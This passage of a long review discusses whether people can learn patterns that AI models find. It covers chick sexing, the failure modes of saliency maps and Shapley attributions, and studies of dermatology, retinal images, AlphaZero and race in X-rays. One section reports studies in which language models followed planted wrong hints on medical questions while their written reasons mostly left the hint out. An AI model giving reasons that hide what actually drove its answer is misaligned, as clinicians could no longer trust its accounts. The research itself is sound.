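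The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a philosopher who had trained as a physician. He wrote that there are "things that we know but cannot tell", such as how we keep our balance on a bicycle. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) gives medical diagnosis as another example. Students can read about symptoms in a textbook, but they learn to recognize a disease only by practising on patients with a teacher's guidance. *Tacit knowledge* (2009), an essay on his ideas, mentions his example of a trainee physician learning to read an X-ray. Recognizing a face is similar, because we can pick a person out at a glance even though almost any description of them fits millions of others.

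People learn all of these skills without a fully stated rule, so a model's rule might be teachable that way too. Polanyi also accepts that someone may work out the details later. He describes experiments in which people saw nonsense syllables, some followed by an electric shock. They began to expect the shock at the right moments, but named the wrong syllables when asked. Once they knew which syllables came before the shock, they could easily spot them.

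### What chick sexers knew

Egg producers want to separate male from female chicks within hours of hatching, when the visible difference is in a bump the size of a pinhead. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that expert chick sexers say they often have no idea how they decide, and that people have made similar claims about experts in medical diagnosis.

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed five professionals about how they had learned. They had practiced by sorting live birds, and experts had checked their work. If sexers disagreed about a chick, they settled its sex by cutting it open and looking at its sex organs. The professionals estimated that they took a little over two months to reach 95% accuracy and about three years to reach their best, above 99%. None of them remembered seeing a simple diagram of what to look for. This suggests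 that people can learn to see a difference from sorted examples without a stated rule. However, the evidence rests on the professionals' memories, and they sorted about a million birds a year.

There was, however, a simple rule that in males the bump bulged outwards and in females it was flat or hollow. Biederman had looked at a set of published pictures on and off for almost twenty years without seeing this difference. Then Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, circled the part of each picture that mattered.

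Biederman and Shiffrar put this on a single sheet with a few sketches and tested it on people who had never sexed a chick. Everyone judged the same 18 pictures twice, in a different order each time:

| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet in between, for about a minute | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who had no instruction | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professionals | 72% | – |

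After reading the sheet, novices also tended to make mistakes on the same pictures as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores across the pictures rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

The novices were not better than the professionals at the real job. The pictures included many rare and difficult birds, and professionals normally work with live chicks, which they can squeeze gently to see the shape of the bump. The two groups of novices also came from different universities. They saw the same pictures again straight away, so the study doesn't show whether they could sex new birds or would remember the rule a month later. But it does show that a skill that takes years to master and is hard for experts to explain can still depend largely on a one-sentence rule.

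The rest of the skill probably came from examples. Biederman and Shiffrar think professionals memorize the rare types for which the simple rule fails. This is close to Goldman and Kearns's idea of teaching an easy rule and then its exceptions. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of rare types could have saved trainees years, because trainees could compare similar birds side by side instead of waiting for them to turn up. Developers could make a similar album from a medical model's cases, provided they had verified them.

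This works only for differences that people can see. According to Biederman and Shiffrar, people easily distinguish a bulge from a hollow, or a straight line from a curve, but are slow and inaccurate at judging how curved or how long something is. A model's rule might depend on such a measurement. "Flag the lesion if its average redness is above 0.437" is a short rule, but a dermatologist would need an instrument to apply it. Biederman and Shiffrar also say that rules combining separate features, such as the number of wheels on a tank and the shape of its hatch, are extraordinarily hard to learn. A rule about two such features needs only three or four examples by Goldman and Kearns's count, so the teaching dimension is a poor guide to what people find difficult to see.

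### Testing what stands in the way

Researchers can test whether a short rule exists if they first decide what form it should take. With twenty findings, there are 21,699 rules that require between one and five of them to be present, and a computer can quickly compare each rule's decisions with the model's. If the best rule matches the model on 80% of patients, no other rule of that form will do better on those patients. A rule of another form might do better, and so might one that uses a concept missing from the list of findings. This makes it much harder to show that no short rule exists than to show that nobody has found one.

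Researchers can test whether people can apply a rule by giving it to them in writing and asking them to judge new cases. If people do well with paper and plenty of time but badly when working in their heads, the rule probably requires them to keep too much in mind. If they still do badly with paper and time, they may be unable to see the features the rule mentions, and an instrument or more practice could help.

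Finding a short rule is harder for an image model because its inputs are not a list of named findings. Someone first has to work out which visible features affect the model's output.

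## Tests of explanation methods, and the case for simpler models

To find out which features affect an image model's output, developers usually use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) hoped that such explanations might eventually teach people. They wrote that once AI is much better than people at a task, the goal of explaining it is to show people how to make better decisions. To do that, an explanation has to be faithful, meaning it identifies what actually drove the output. A doctor may find an explanation sensible even if it isn't faithful.

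### How the main methods work

Grad-CAM produces a saliency map. An image network turns a picture into a stack of feature maps, coarse grids in which each cell holds a number for how strongly some pattern is present at that spot. Later calculations turn the last stack into a score for each diagnosis. Grad-CAM works backwards from one of these scores:

1. It calculates the gradient, which is how much the score would change if each cell in the last feature maps rose slightly.
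2. It averages the gradients across each feature map, which gives that map a weight.
3. It multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds the results together, cell by cell.
4. It replaces negative totals with zero, stretches the grid over the picture and colours it.

Suppose there are two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.5. A cell with values of 4 and 0 totals 2 and lights up. A cell with values of 1 and 3 totals −1 and stays dark, although it contains evidence against the diagnosis. One network that Selvaraju and colleagues used had a final grid of 14 by 14 cells. On a chest X-ray 35 cm wide, each cell of that grid would be 2.5 cm across.

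For tables of clinical data, the usual method is feature attribution, which divides a model's output among the patient's findings. The popular program SHAP does this with Shapley values, which come from game theory. Take two invented models that estimate the risk of meningitis:

| Findings | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| Fever only | 20% | 30% |
| Stiff neck only | 30% | 40% |
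| Both | 60% | 60% |

For a patient with both findings, fever raises model A's estimate by 10 points if it is added first and by 30 if it is added after the stiff neck. The Shapley value of fever is the average, 20 points. The stiff neck adds 20 points if it is added first and 40 if it is added after fever, so its Shapley value is 30. Together the two values account for the 50 points between 10% and 60%. Model B gives the same Shapley values, but its findings always add the same amount instead of reinforcing each other as they do in model A. A doctor who saw only the Shapley values could not tell which rule to learn.

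Software can also explain an output by showing similar past cases. A network reduces each image to a list of numbers just before its final step. The software finds the training cases whose lists are closest to the new patient's and displays them with their labels. Five similar lesions that biopsies proved harmless are evidence for a dermatologist, but she still has to work out what they have in common, which could be a pattern of pigment or the clinic's camera.

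A counterfactual image is the patient's own picture, altered just enough to change the classifier's output. A second network, trained to produce realistic images, edits the picture until the classifier's score crosses the threshold. If a lesion's edge gets smoother as its melanoma score falls, the edge probably affects the score. This is more useful to a learner than a coloured patch, because it shows which feature of the edge matters. But the second network may change several features at once, including some that no disease would change.

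Language models can write out their reasons. They produce text a word or so at a time, each word depending on those before it, so reasons written before an answer can influence it. But they may not, and the model might have given the same answer after writing quite different reasons.

### Randomizing the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a test that doesn't require knowing the right explanation. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the saliency maps. Since this destroyed everything the network had learned, a map that reflected its learning should have changed.

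Maps from Grad-CAM changed, and so did maps of the plain gradient for each pixel. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which left no real pattern to learn, and Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images.

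The results of this test depend on the task. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tried eight methods on chest X-rays, and Guided Backpropagation passed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that Guided Backpropagation also passed on specially designed tasks. A pass shows only that the map depends on the model's parameters, not that it highlights the right place.

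Arun and colleagues also compared the maps with the areas that experts had marked as abnormal. All eight methods failed at least one of the study's four criteria. As a baseline for pneumonia, they averaged all the marked areas in the training and validation data into one map, which they used for every patient. This map located pneumonia better than seven of the eight methods. The eighth, XRAI, did better than the averaged map but failed the randomization test.

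### Comparing maps with radiologists' markings

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, show that the gap remains. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford, and at two hospitals in Hanoi. On 520 findings from Stanford, they checked whether the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the area that experts had outlined. The point was inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with a conventional image network and 38.1% with a newer type called a vision transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, placed it inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

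A saliency map that misses the area a radiologist outlined may still be faithful, because the network may have used something outside that area. *MedicalPatchNet*, a paper on a self-explaining X-ray model, gives the example of an enlarged heart. Radiologists outline the whole heart, but a saliency map typically highlights only the edges that best distinguish an enlarged heart from a normal one. A map can also match the radiologist's outline even though the network relied on something else.

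Researchers can test faithfulness more directly by changing part of the image and running the model again. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) covered X-rays one small square at a time, 256 squares per image, to see whether the highlighted squares affected the output most. It also ran two comparisons against experts' markings. Every model that handled both images and text failed at least one of the three tests, while ordinary X-ray classifiers passed all three.

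Covering a square creates an image unlike any real X-ray, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) warns that the results of such tests depend on the size of the squares and what replaces them. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) instead makes realistic edits to the area a radiologist marked and keeps only the cases in which the edit changes the model's answer. In those cases, researchers know that the model used the area too.

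Chapagai and colleagues also asked whether a map can warn a doctor that a particular output is wrong. Between 47% and 66% of the abnormalities that their networks flagged were false alarms, so a warning would have been valuable. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, on the theory that a map that strays elsewhere signals a mistake. For the conventional network, keeping only half of the flags had these effects:

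| Flags kept | False alarms, original hospital | False alarms, Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.6% | 56.6% |
| The half with maps most concentrated on the chest | 64.8% | 50.3% |
| The half with scores furthest above the threshold | – | 42.1% |

Well-placed maps were associated with slightly more false alarms at the original hospital but fewer in Hanoi, so a doctor who had learned to trust them in one hospital could be misled in another. The model's own score was a better guide. Adding the maps to an error detector that was based on the model's confidence and set up at the original hospital never raised the detector's AUROC by more than 0.011.

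### When attribution is no better than guessing

Someone who sees that a blood test contributed +10 points to a patient's risk will probably assume that a higher value means a higher risk. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this inference can fail completely. Two more invented models show how:

| Blood test value | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
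|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, model C | 10% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 30% |
| Risk, model D | 30% | 35% | 30% | 25% | 10% |

SHAP compares a patient with a baseline, usually a group of other patients. Suppose half the baseline patients have a blood test value of 1 and half have 9, and their average risk is 20% in both models. A patient with a value of 5 has a risk of 30% in both, so the blood test's attribution is +10 points in both. But raising the value from 5 to 6 increases the risk in model C and lowers it in model D. The attribution compares the risk at 5 with the risks at 1 and 9, so it doesn't show how the risk changes near 5.

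The theorem extends this to many features under three conditions:

- The attributions must add up to the difference between the patient's output and the baseline average. Also, if a model just adds together a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution must depend only on its own function. SHAP and another common method, Integrated Gradients, satisfy both requirements.
- The feature must be able to vary around the patient's value, and the baseline must include values further away.
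- The possible models must be flexible enough to behave in any given way near the patient and differently elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are, but linear models aren't.

Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature. Call their success rate on rising models the sensitivity and on falling models the specificity, taking the least favourable model in each case. The theorem states that:

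specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing does equally well. A coin toss gives 50% for both, and always answering "rises" gives 100% and 0%.

This result covers the worst case, and the methods might work better on the networks that people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested small networks on five data tables and three image collections, none of them medical. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. On some of the tables, simpler methods that use only small changes around the case did much better. On images, every method was about as good as guessing.

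The theorem shows that Shapley values don't answer the question a learner is likely to ask, though it doesn't show that they are wrong as a way of dividing up an output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering that question directly, by changing the feature and running the model again. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of models that are sensitive to ten pixels of a watermark, without false alarms. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when features are correlated, scoring them one at a time can fail even for very simple models, but scoring groups of features can work.

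### Whether written reasons drove the answer

Language models can also be tested by changing something and running the model again. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to three models current in 2025, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model listed up to five reasons for its answer and quoted the part of the question behind each one. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer.

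They also added a hint to each question, such as "the correct answer is option B". When the hint was wrong, the models chose the suggested answer 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned the hint. Claude's mentioned it about half the time, though Claude followed wrong hints about as often as the others.

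In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar deletion test with six models and 150 questions. Deleting a concept that a model had cited changed its answer 23.3% of the time (21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for incorrect ones). Bolla and colleagues take this as a sign that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

The deletion tests are weaker evidence than the hint tests. If a patient has three classic signs of meningitis, a good doctor would make the same diagnosis from any two of them, but all three would still be her reasons. Easy questions probably contain more redundant clues, which could explain why correct answers changed less often. An unsure model may also change its answer when asked again, even if nothing is deleted. In the hint tests, the researchers knew that the hint had changed the answer and could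 see that the explanation left it out.

Results outside medicine are similar but not uniformly bad. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), when models trained to reason at length rely on a hint, they mention it less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which such models were still much more faithful than models without that training. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. This suggests that the reasons given for a hard case may be more trustworthy than those for a case the model could have answered at once. The clinical tests are small, though, and mostly use multiple-choice questions. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found no clinical study that compared a model's internal workings with its stated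 reasons.

### The asthma rule

One way to avoid unfaithful explanations is to use a model that people can read. The best-known argument for doing so comes from work on pneumonia that Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

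The rule accurately described the records, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. But the rule was dangerous as a guide to who could go home.

The researchers decided not to use the neural network. They could have corrected it for asthma, but it might have learned other dangerous patterns that no readable rule had revealed. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features. Doctors can see each curve on a graph and delete or redraw it. Like the neural network, the new model had learned that asthma lowers the risk, and it gave similarly low risks to people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. Its AUROC on the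 pneumonia data was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, a much less readable model that combines many decision trees.

Doctors spotted the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew, but a real discovery would do that too. A readable model lets doctors see a surprising rule, but they need other evidence, such as how the hospital treated the patients the rule describes, to decide whether to learn it or remove it from the model.

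### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that developers should build interpretable models from the start. She points out that an explanation that perfectly matched the original model could replace it. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong, and the user can't tell when. She also shows two saliency maps for a picture of a husky, one for the correct answer and one for "flute", that look almost the same. Such maps show which parts of an image a network used, but little about how it used them.

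She responds to the worry about accuracy by arguing that many different models usually fit a limited set of data about equally well. The more of these models there are, the more likely that at least one is simple. She concedes that finding a simple one can take a lot of computing and expert knowledge.

For tables of clinical data, the evidence mostly supports her. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies that compared logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, with more flexible machine learning. They found no average difference in AUROC in the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, and machine learning did better only in those with a high risk. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven models built from readable curves with seven standard alternatives on 20 data tables, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. But the gap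 in accuracy between opaque and readable models may be reopening. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) found that TabPFN, an opaque network pretrained on millions of artificial tables, clearly outperformed earlier methods on tables with up to 10,000 rows.

Developers have so far made image models only partly readable. MedicalPatchNet divides an X-ray into squares, scores each one separately and averages the scores, and it is about as accurate as a conventional network. A doctor can see how much each square contributed, but not why it got its score. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a network to rate named features of knee X-rays, such as bone spurs, and then calculate the severity of arthritis from those ratings alone. It performed as well as an ordinary network. A doctor can read and correct the second step, but can't see how the network recognizes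 bone spurs, and the list of features includes only those that experts had already thought to name.

No readable model comes close to large language models at answering the range of questions people ask them in text. For a single prediction, however, developers can have a language model turn clinical notes into yes-or-no answers and then apply a short rule to those answers, as in Feng and colleagues' work on brain injury.

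### Relying on validation instead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, agree with Rudin about post-hoc explanations but draw a different conclusion. They describe a heat map of a chest X-ray in which a model has detected pneumonia. The highlighted area contains several features, and the map doesn't show which of them mattered. A doctor will naturally assume that the model used the feature she would have used, and feel reassured. They argue that current methods cannot justify a decision about a single patient, and that thorough testing on many patients is a better safeguard. They still think explanations can help developers look for faults across a whole system.

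Chapagai and colleagues' results fit this view closely, since the maps changed from one hospital to another but didn't show which outputs were wrong. The argument is weaker against readable models, because doctors don't have to guess which feature mattered.

Alex John London, a philosopher, goes further in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand the mood stabilizer lithium. They were justified in using these drugs because they had evidence that the drugs helped. Medicine has also adopted treatments that made sense in theory but proved useless or harmful. London concludes that proven accuracy can matter more than an explanation, and that insisting on explanations could deprive patients of better decisions. He adds that developers should validate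 a system for a specific task and that doctors should use it only for that task.

The comparison with drugs is strong, but it sets a higher standard than most models have met. A drug trial measures whether patients do better, whereas a test on old records measures only a model's accuracy. The asthma rule would have passed such a test, because new asthma patients at the same hospitals would also have gone to intensive care. To justify using a model they don't understand to send patients home, researchers would need the kind of trial that van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend, which compares patients' outcomes with and without the model.

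Even a successful trial would not show doctors what pattern the model had found. A post-hoc explanation can still suggest where to look, provided someone then tests the suggestion on verified cases.

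## Experiments in which people learned a rule that AI had found

A few groups have taken a pattern from a trained model and taught it to people. The full route has four steps:

1. An explanation method suggests which part of the data affects the model's output.
2. A person turns the suggestion into a hypothesis.
3. Researchers test the hypothesis on verified cases that played no part in suggesting it.
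4. People learn the result and judge new cases without the model.

### Sun damage around a skin lesion

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) trained a network to sort photographs of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses. It was right on 80.3% of a public test set. The group's earlier work had found that the network outperformed experts partly because of pigmented actinic keratoses. Actinic keratoses are rough patches that can turn into cancer, and doctors often mistake the pigmented kind for something else.

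The researchers made Grad-CAM saliency maps for the whole training collection and used hand-drawn outlines to separate each lesion from the skin around it. When the network predicted actinic keratosis, the maps highlighted the surrounding skin about 0.48 times as strongly as the lesion, compared with 0.32 times for the other diagnoses. The researchers used medical knowledge to work out what about the skin might matter. Years of sunlight cause actinic keratoses, so the skin around them is always sun-damaged, which is often not true of other lesions. The researchers suspected that doctors miss this clue because they concentrate on the lesion.

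They then taught the clue to 189 fourth-year medical students. The students heard a 30-minute introduction to dermoscopy (examining skin under magnification) and diagnosed 25 photographs, six of which showed lesions of this class. The lecturer then told them about the sun-damaged skin, and they took the same test again. Correct diagnoses rose from 32.5% to 47.3% for the six lesions and from 55.2% to 59.1% overall.

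The average student recognized about two of the six lesions before hearing the clue and nearly three afterwards. The study had no control group, but the score on the other 19 photographs, which stayed at about 12, is a partial check on other explanations for the gain. If seeing the photographs a second time had been enough to help, that score should have risen too. If students had just started answering "actinic keratosis" more often, they would probably have lost some correct answers elsewhere. But a student whose first answer was a wrong guess could switch to the diagnosis the lecturer had just mentioned without losing a correct answer. A second group that repeated the test without the clue would have shown how much of the gain came from repetition, and new photographs would have shown whether students could apply the clue to lesions they hadn't seen. The second test came straight after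 the teaching, so we don't know whether the gain lasted.

We also do not know whether the network used sun damage, because Tschandl and colleagues did not edit the background of the photographs to see whether the output changed. Dermatologists already knew that sunlight causes these lesions, and an experienced teacher might have thought of the clue without a network. The network's contribution was a reason to look at the background. To measure how much that helped, researchers could teach one group the network's clue and another group a clue chosen by an expert, then test both on new lesions some weeks later.

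### Seeing the network's output instead

Tschandl and colleagues also tested what happens when people can see the network's output while they make a diagnosis. The 302 participants came from 41 countries, and more than half were board-certified dermatologists. They judged each photograph unaided and then again with one of four kinds of help:

| Help | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| The network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% |
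| The network's probability that the lesion was malignant | No improvement |
| Similar past cases, found by the network, with their diagnoses | No improvement |
| How often earlier human raters had chosen each diagnosis | Improved |

The similar cases came closest to teaching, because participants had to work out for themselves what the images had in common. Participants increasingly ignored the similar cases, which took about 16.5 seconds to use, compared with 4.6 seconds for the network's seven probabilities. Other ways of displaying similar cases might work better.

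The least experienced participants changed their diagnosis most often. Experts gained only when they were unsure, which the researchers judged by how long the experts took to answer.

In another experiment, with 155 participants, the researchers altered some of the network's probabilities to favour a random wrong diagnosis. The median participant's accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points with the real output and fell by 6.3 points with the altered output, which misled experts too. A doctor who has learned to check for sun damage can do so without the network, so a fault in its output on a given day doesn't affect her, but if the clue is wrong, she may apply it to every patient she sees.

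For the class that includes actinic keratoses, seeing the network's probabilities raised accuracy by 31.5 points, about twice what the students gained from the clue. The comparison is rough because the participants and photographs were different, but the network may well have used more than the skin around the lesion.

### Telling men's eyes from women's

Neural networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists normally cannot do. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used this task to test all four steps of the route. Sex is of little diagnostic use here, but the task suited the test because nearly every medical dataset records sex and the doctors would start without the skill.

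The researchers trained a network on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes to classify them as male or female. Its AUROC was 0.66 on one set of new photographs and 0.73 on another. Saliency maps highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. A second method altered photographs to raise the network's score for "male" or "female", and the "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper disc. The team used these pictures to write 14 specific hypotheses, including that men's vessels have more branches.

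They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, and nine held up. They tested those nine again on another 400, this time correcting for the number of tests, and five remained. The table gives the size of each difference in standard deviations:

| Difference in men's eyes | First 100 photographs | Next 400 |
|---|---|---|
| More points where vessels meet or divide | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 |
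| Darker area around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Greater total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| More vessel coverage in the upper outer retina | 0.61 | 0.19 |

Every difference was smaller in the second sample. This usually happens when researchers pick the significant results from a small sample, because chance has exaggerated some of them. The difference in optic disc size fell from 0.71 to 0.12, so it failed the second test. The differences in the last two rows of the table only just passed. Without the second test, the team would have taught doctors several differences that may not exist.

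Then 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs took a test of 100 pairs of images. Each pair showed a man's eye and a woman's eye, and participants had to choose the man's. Before a second test, they had about 15 minutes of training, which consisted of a short presentation on the differences and 50 practice pairs, with the right answer shown after each.

| Group | Before training | After training |
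|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| People without experience | 52.0% | 66.2% |

Both groups started at chance and improved equally, so years of examining retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with the chick-sexing study, in which novices quickly learned a simple rule once someone had found it.

These scores can be compared directly with the network's AUROC, which also measures how often it ranks a man's eye above a woman's. After training, people were about as good as the network had been on its weaker set and somewhat worse than on its stronger one, although the people and the network may have been tested on different photographs. Delavari and colleagues suggest that people may have learned everything they could from the network. But a network that Google researchers had trained on about 1.8 million photographs reached 0.97,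 so people have not yet been taught most of the information about sex that a retina contains.

The five differences may not explain the whole improvement either. If the measurements follow a bell curve, someone who always chose the eye with more vessel junctions would be right about 58% of the time. Combining all five differences perfectly would give about 65% if they were independent, but three of them describe the same branching network, so the real figure is probably lower. Yet people scored 66% by eye. Either the test pairs were unusually clear or people learned something else from the 50 practice pairs. The study had no later test and no comparison group that did the practice without the presentation. Such a group would have helped to separate the effect of the AI's hypotheses from that of ordinary outcome feedback.

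### Why a verified difference may not be the model's rule

The second and third steps of the retina study tested whether men's and women's eyes differ, but not whether the network used those differences. For example, men's vessels could be longer while the network relied on a sex difference in retinal colour. To find out which features the network used, researchers would have to edit the photographs, say by lightening the area around the disc, and check whether its output changed.

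The saliency maps are weak evidence on this point. Delavari and colleagues multiplied a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, and Adebayo's group found in randomization tests that Guided Backpropagation behaved much like an edge detector. Blood vessels and the rim of the optic disc are the most prominent edges in a retinal photograph, so the maps might have highlighted them whatever the network had learned.

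People can also find such differences without maps. If a network can do a task, researchers know there is something to look for. Prompted by the success of earlier networks, another group measured about 40 features chosen from clinical knowledge and found several that differed by sex. Together these features classified 77.9% of eyes correctly, although the group had not corrected for testing so many at once.

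For a doctor, it matters more that a difference is real than that the network used it. Not knowing whether the network used it matters when she wants to predict what the model will do with her next patient, or when researchers claim she has learned the model's own rule.

### Teaching grandmasters with AlphaZero

In both medical studies, people had to put the pattern into words before they could teach it. In a chess experiment, researchers taught an AI's ideas without putting them into words. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program for ideas that grandmasters did not have.

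AlphaZero's network turns each position into long lists of numbers, one of them 16,384 numbers long. The program also calculates ahead, comparing possible sequences of moves. The researchers treated a concept as a set of weights on the numbers in one list and looked for concepts as follows:

1. They chose positions in which a strong version of AlphaZero and a slightly weaker one preferred different moves.
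2. For each position, they took the sequence of moves that AlphaZero had chosen and some that it had rejected.
3. A computer looked for weights that gave the chosen sequence a higher total than the rejected ones at every step, while keeping the weights as small and as few as possible.

Suppose the lists have only three numbers. The chosen sequence gives (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 6, 1), while a rejected one gives (2, 3, 4) and then (3, 2, 5). A weight on the second number alone is enough to give the chosen sequence the higher total at each step, because 5 is more than 3 and 6 is more than 2. In a similar search that allowed for concepts AlphaZero tries to avoid, the chosen sequence had to have the lower total.

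The team then filtered the concepts from this search for teachability and novelty. To test teachability, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, to see whether it improved more than a version trained on random positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test novelty, they tried to rebuild each remaining concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

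Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to solve puzzles covering three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, without a name or description of the concepts, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
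| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Together | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further, to provoke a Black pawn into attacking it, and then retreated it to the natural square. The pawn's advance had weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is normally considered a bad trade. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues try to describe what the puzzles have in common, but warn that their description may not capture the concept. If the grandmaster did learn it, then a person acquired tacit knowledge from a machine.

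Grandmasters can learn a concept from as few as about four worked examples because their knowledge rules out most other explanations of a move, which lowers the teaching dimension. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Each test had only about four puzzles per concept, so a few easy ones could account for some of these changes. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely in players who search for such moves anyway, but a control group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have tested it. The researchers call the result a proof of concept.

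### What chess has that medicine lacks

Chess suits this method in ways that medicine doesn't. AlphaZero is clearly better than the people it might teach, whereas the average dermatologist and the average melanoma program perform about equally well. Players have recorded their games for centuries, which gives researchers a good idea of what experts already know. Medical records contain doctors' decisions but much less of what they noticed. A chess program can also produce as many new positions as a teacher wants and play out the alternatives to any move, while a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice to see which decision was better.

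The board also contains everything relevant to the next move, and nothing on it depends on who set it up. A medical image may carry traces of the scanner or the hospital, and a concept taken from the model could turn out to be one of these traces. A novelty filter would make this worse, because doctors don't know such patterns either and the filter would keep them. Any medical version would therefore need to test the concepts on verified cases from other hospitals, a step that Schut and colleagues could do without.

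Even in chess, the most useful parts of a network may be the hardest to translate into human concepts. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another grandmaster-level program in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They could detect familiar human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in the program's early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers that drive its best play.

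### Race in X-rays, where the hypotheses failed

The route from model to person stops if nobody can think of a hypothesis that survives testing. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that networks could predict the race patients had reported for themselves from chest X-rays, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99, even at hospitals that had not supplied training data. Radiologists generally believe this is almost impossible. The researchers tried to explain the result by giving simpler models the information they thought the networks might be using:

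| Information used to predict race | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age and breast density | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.91 to 0.99 |

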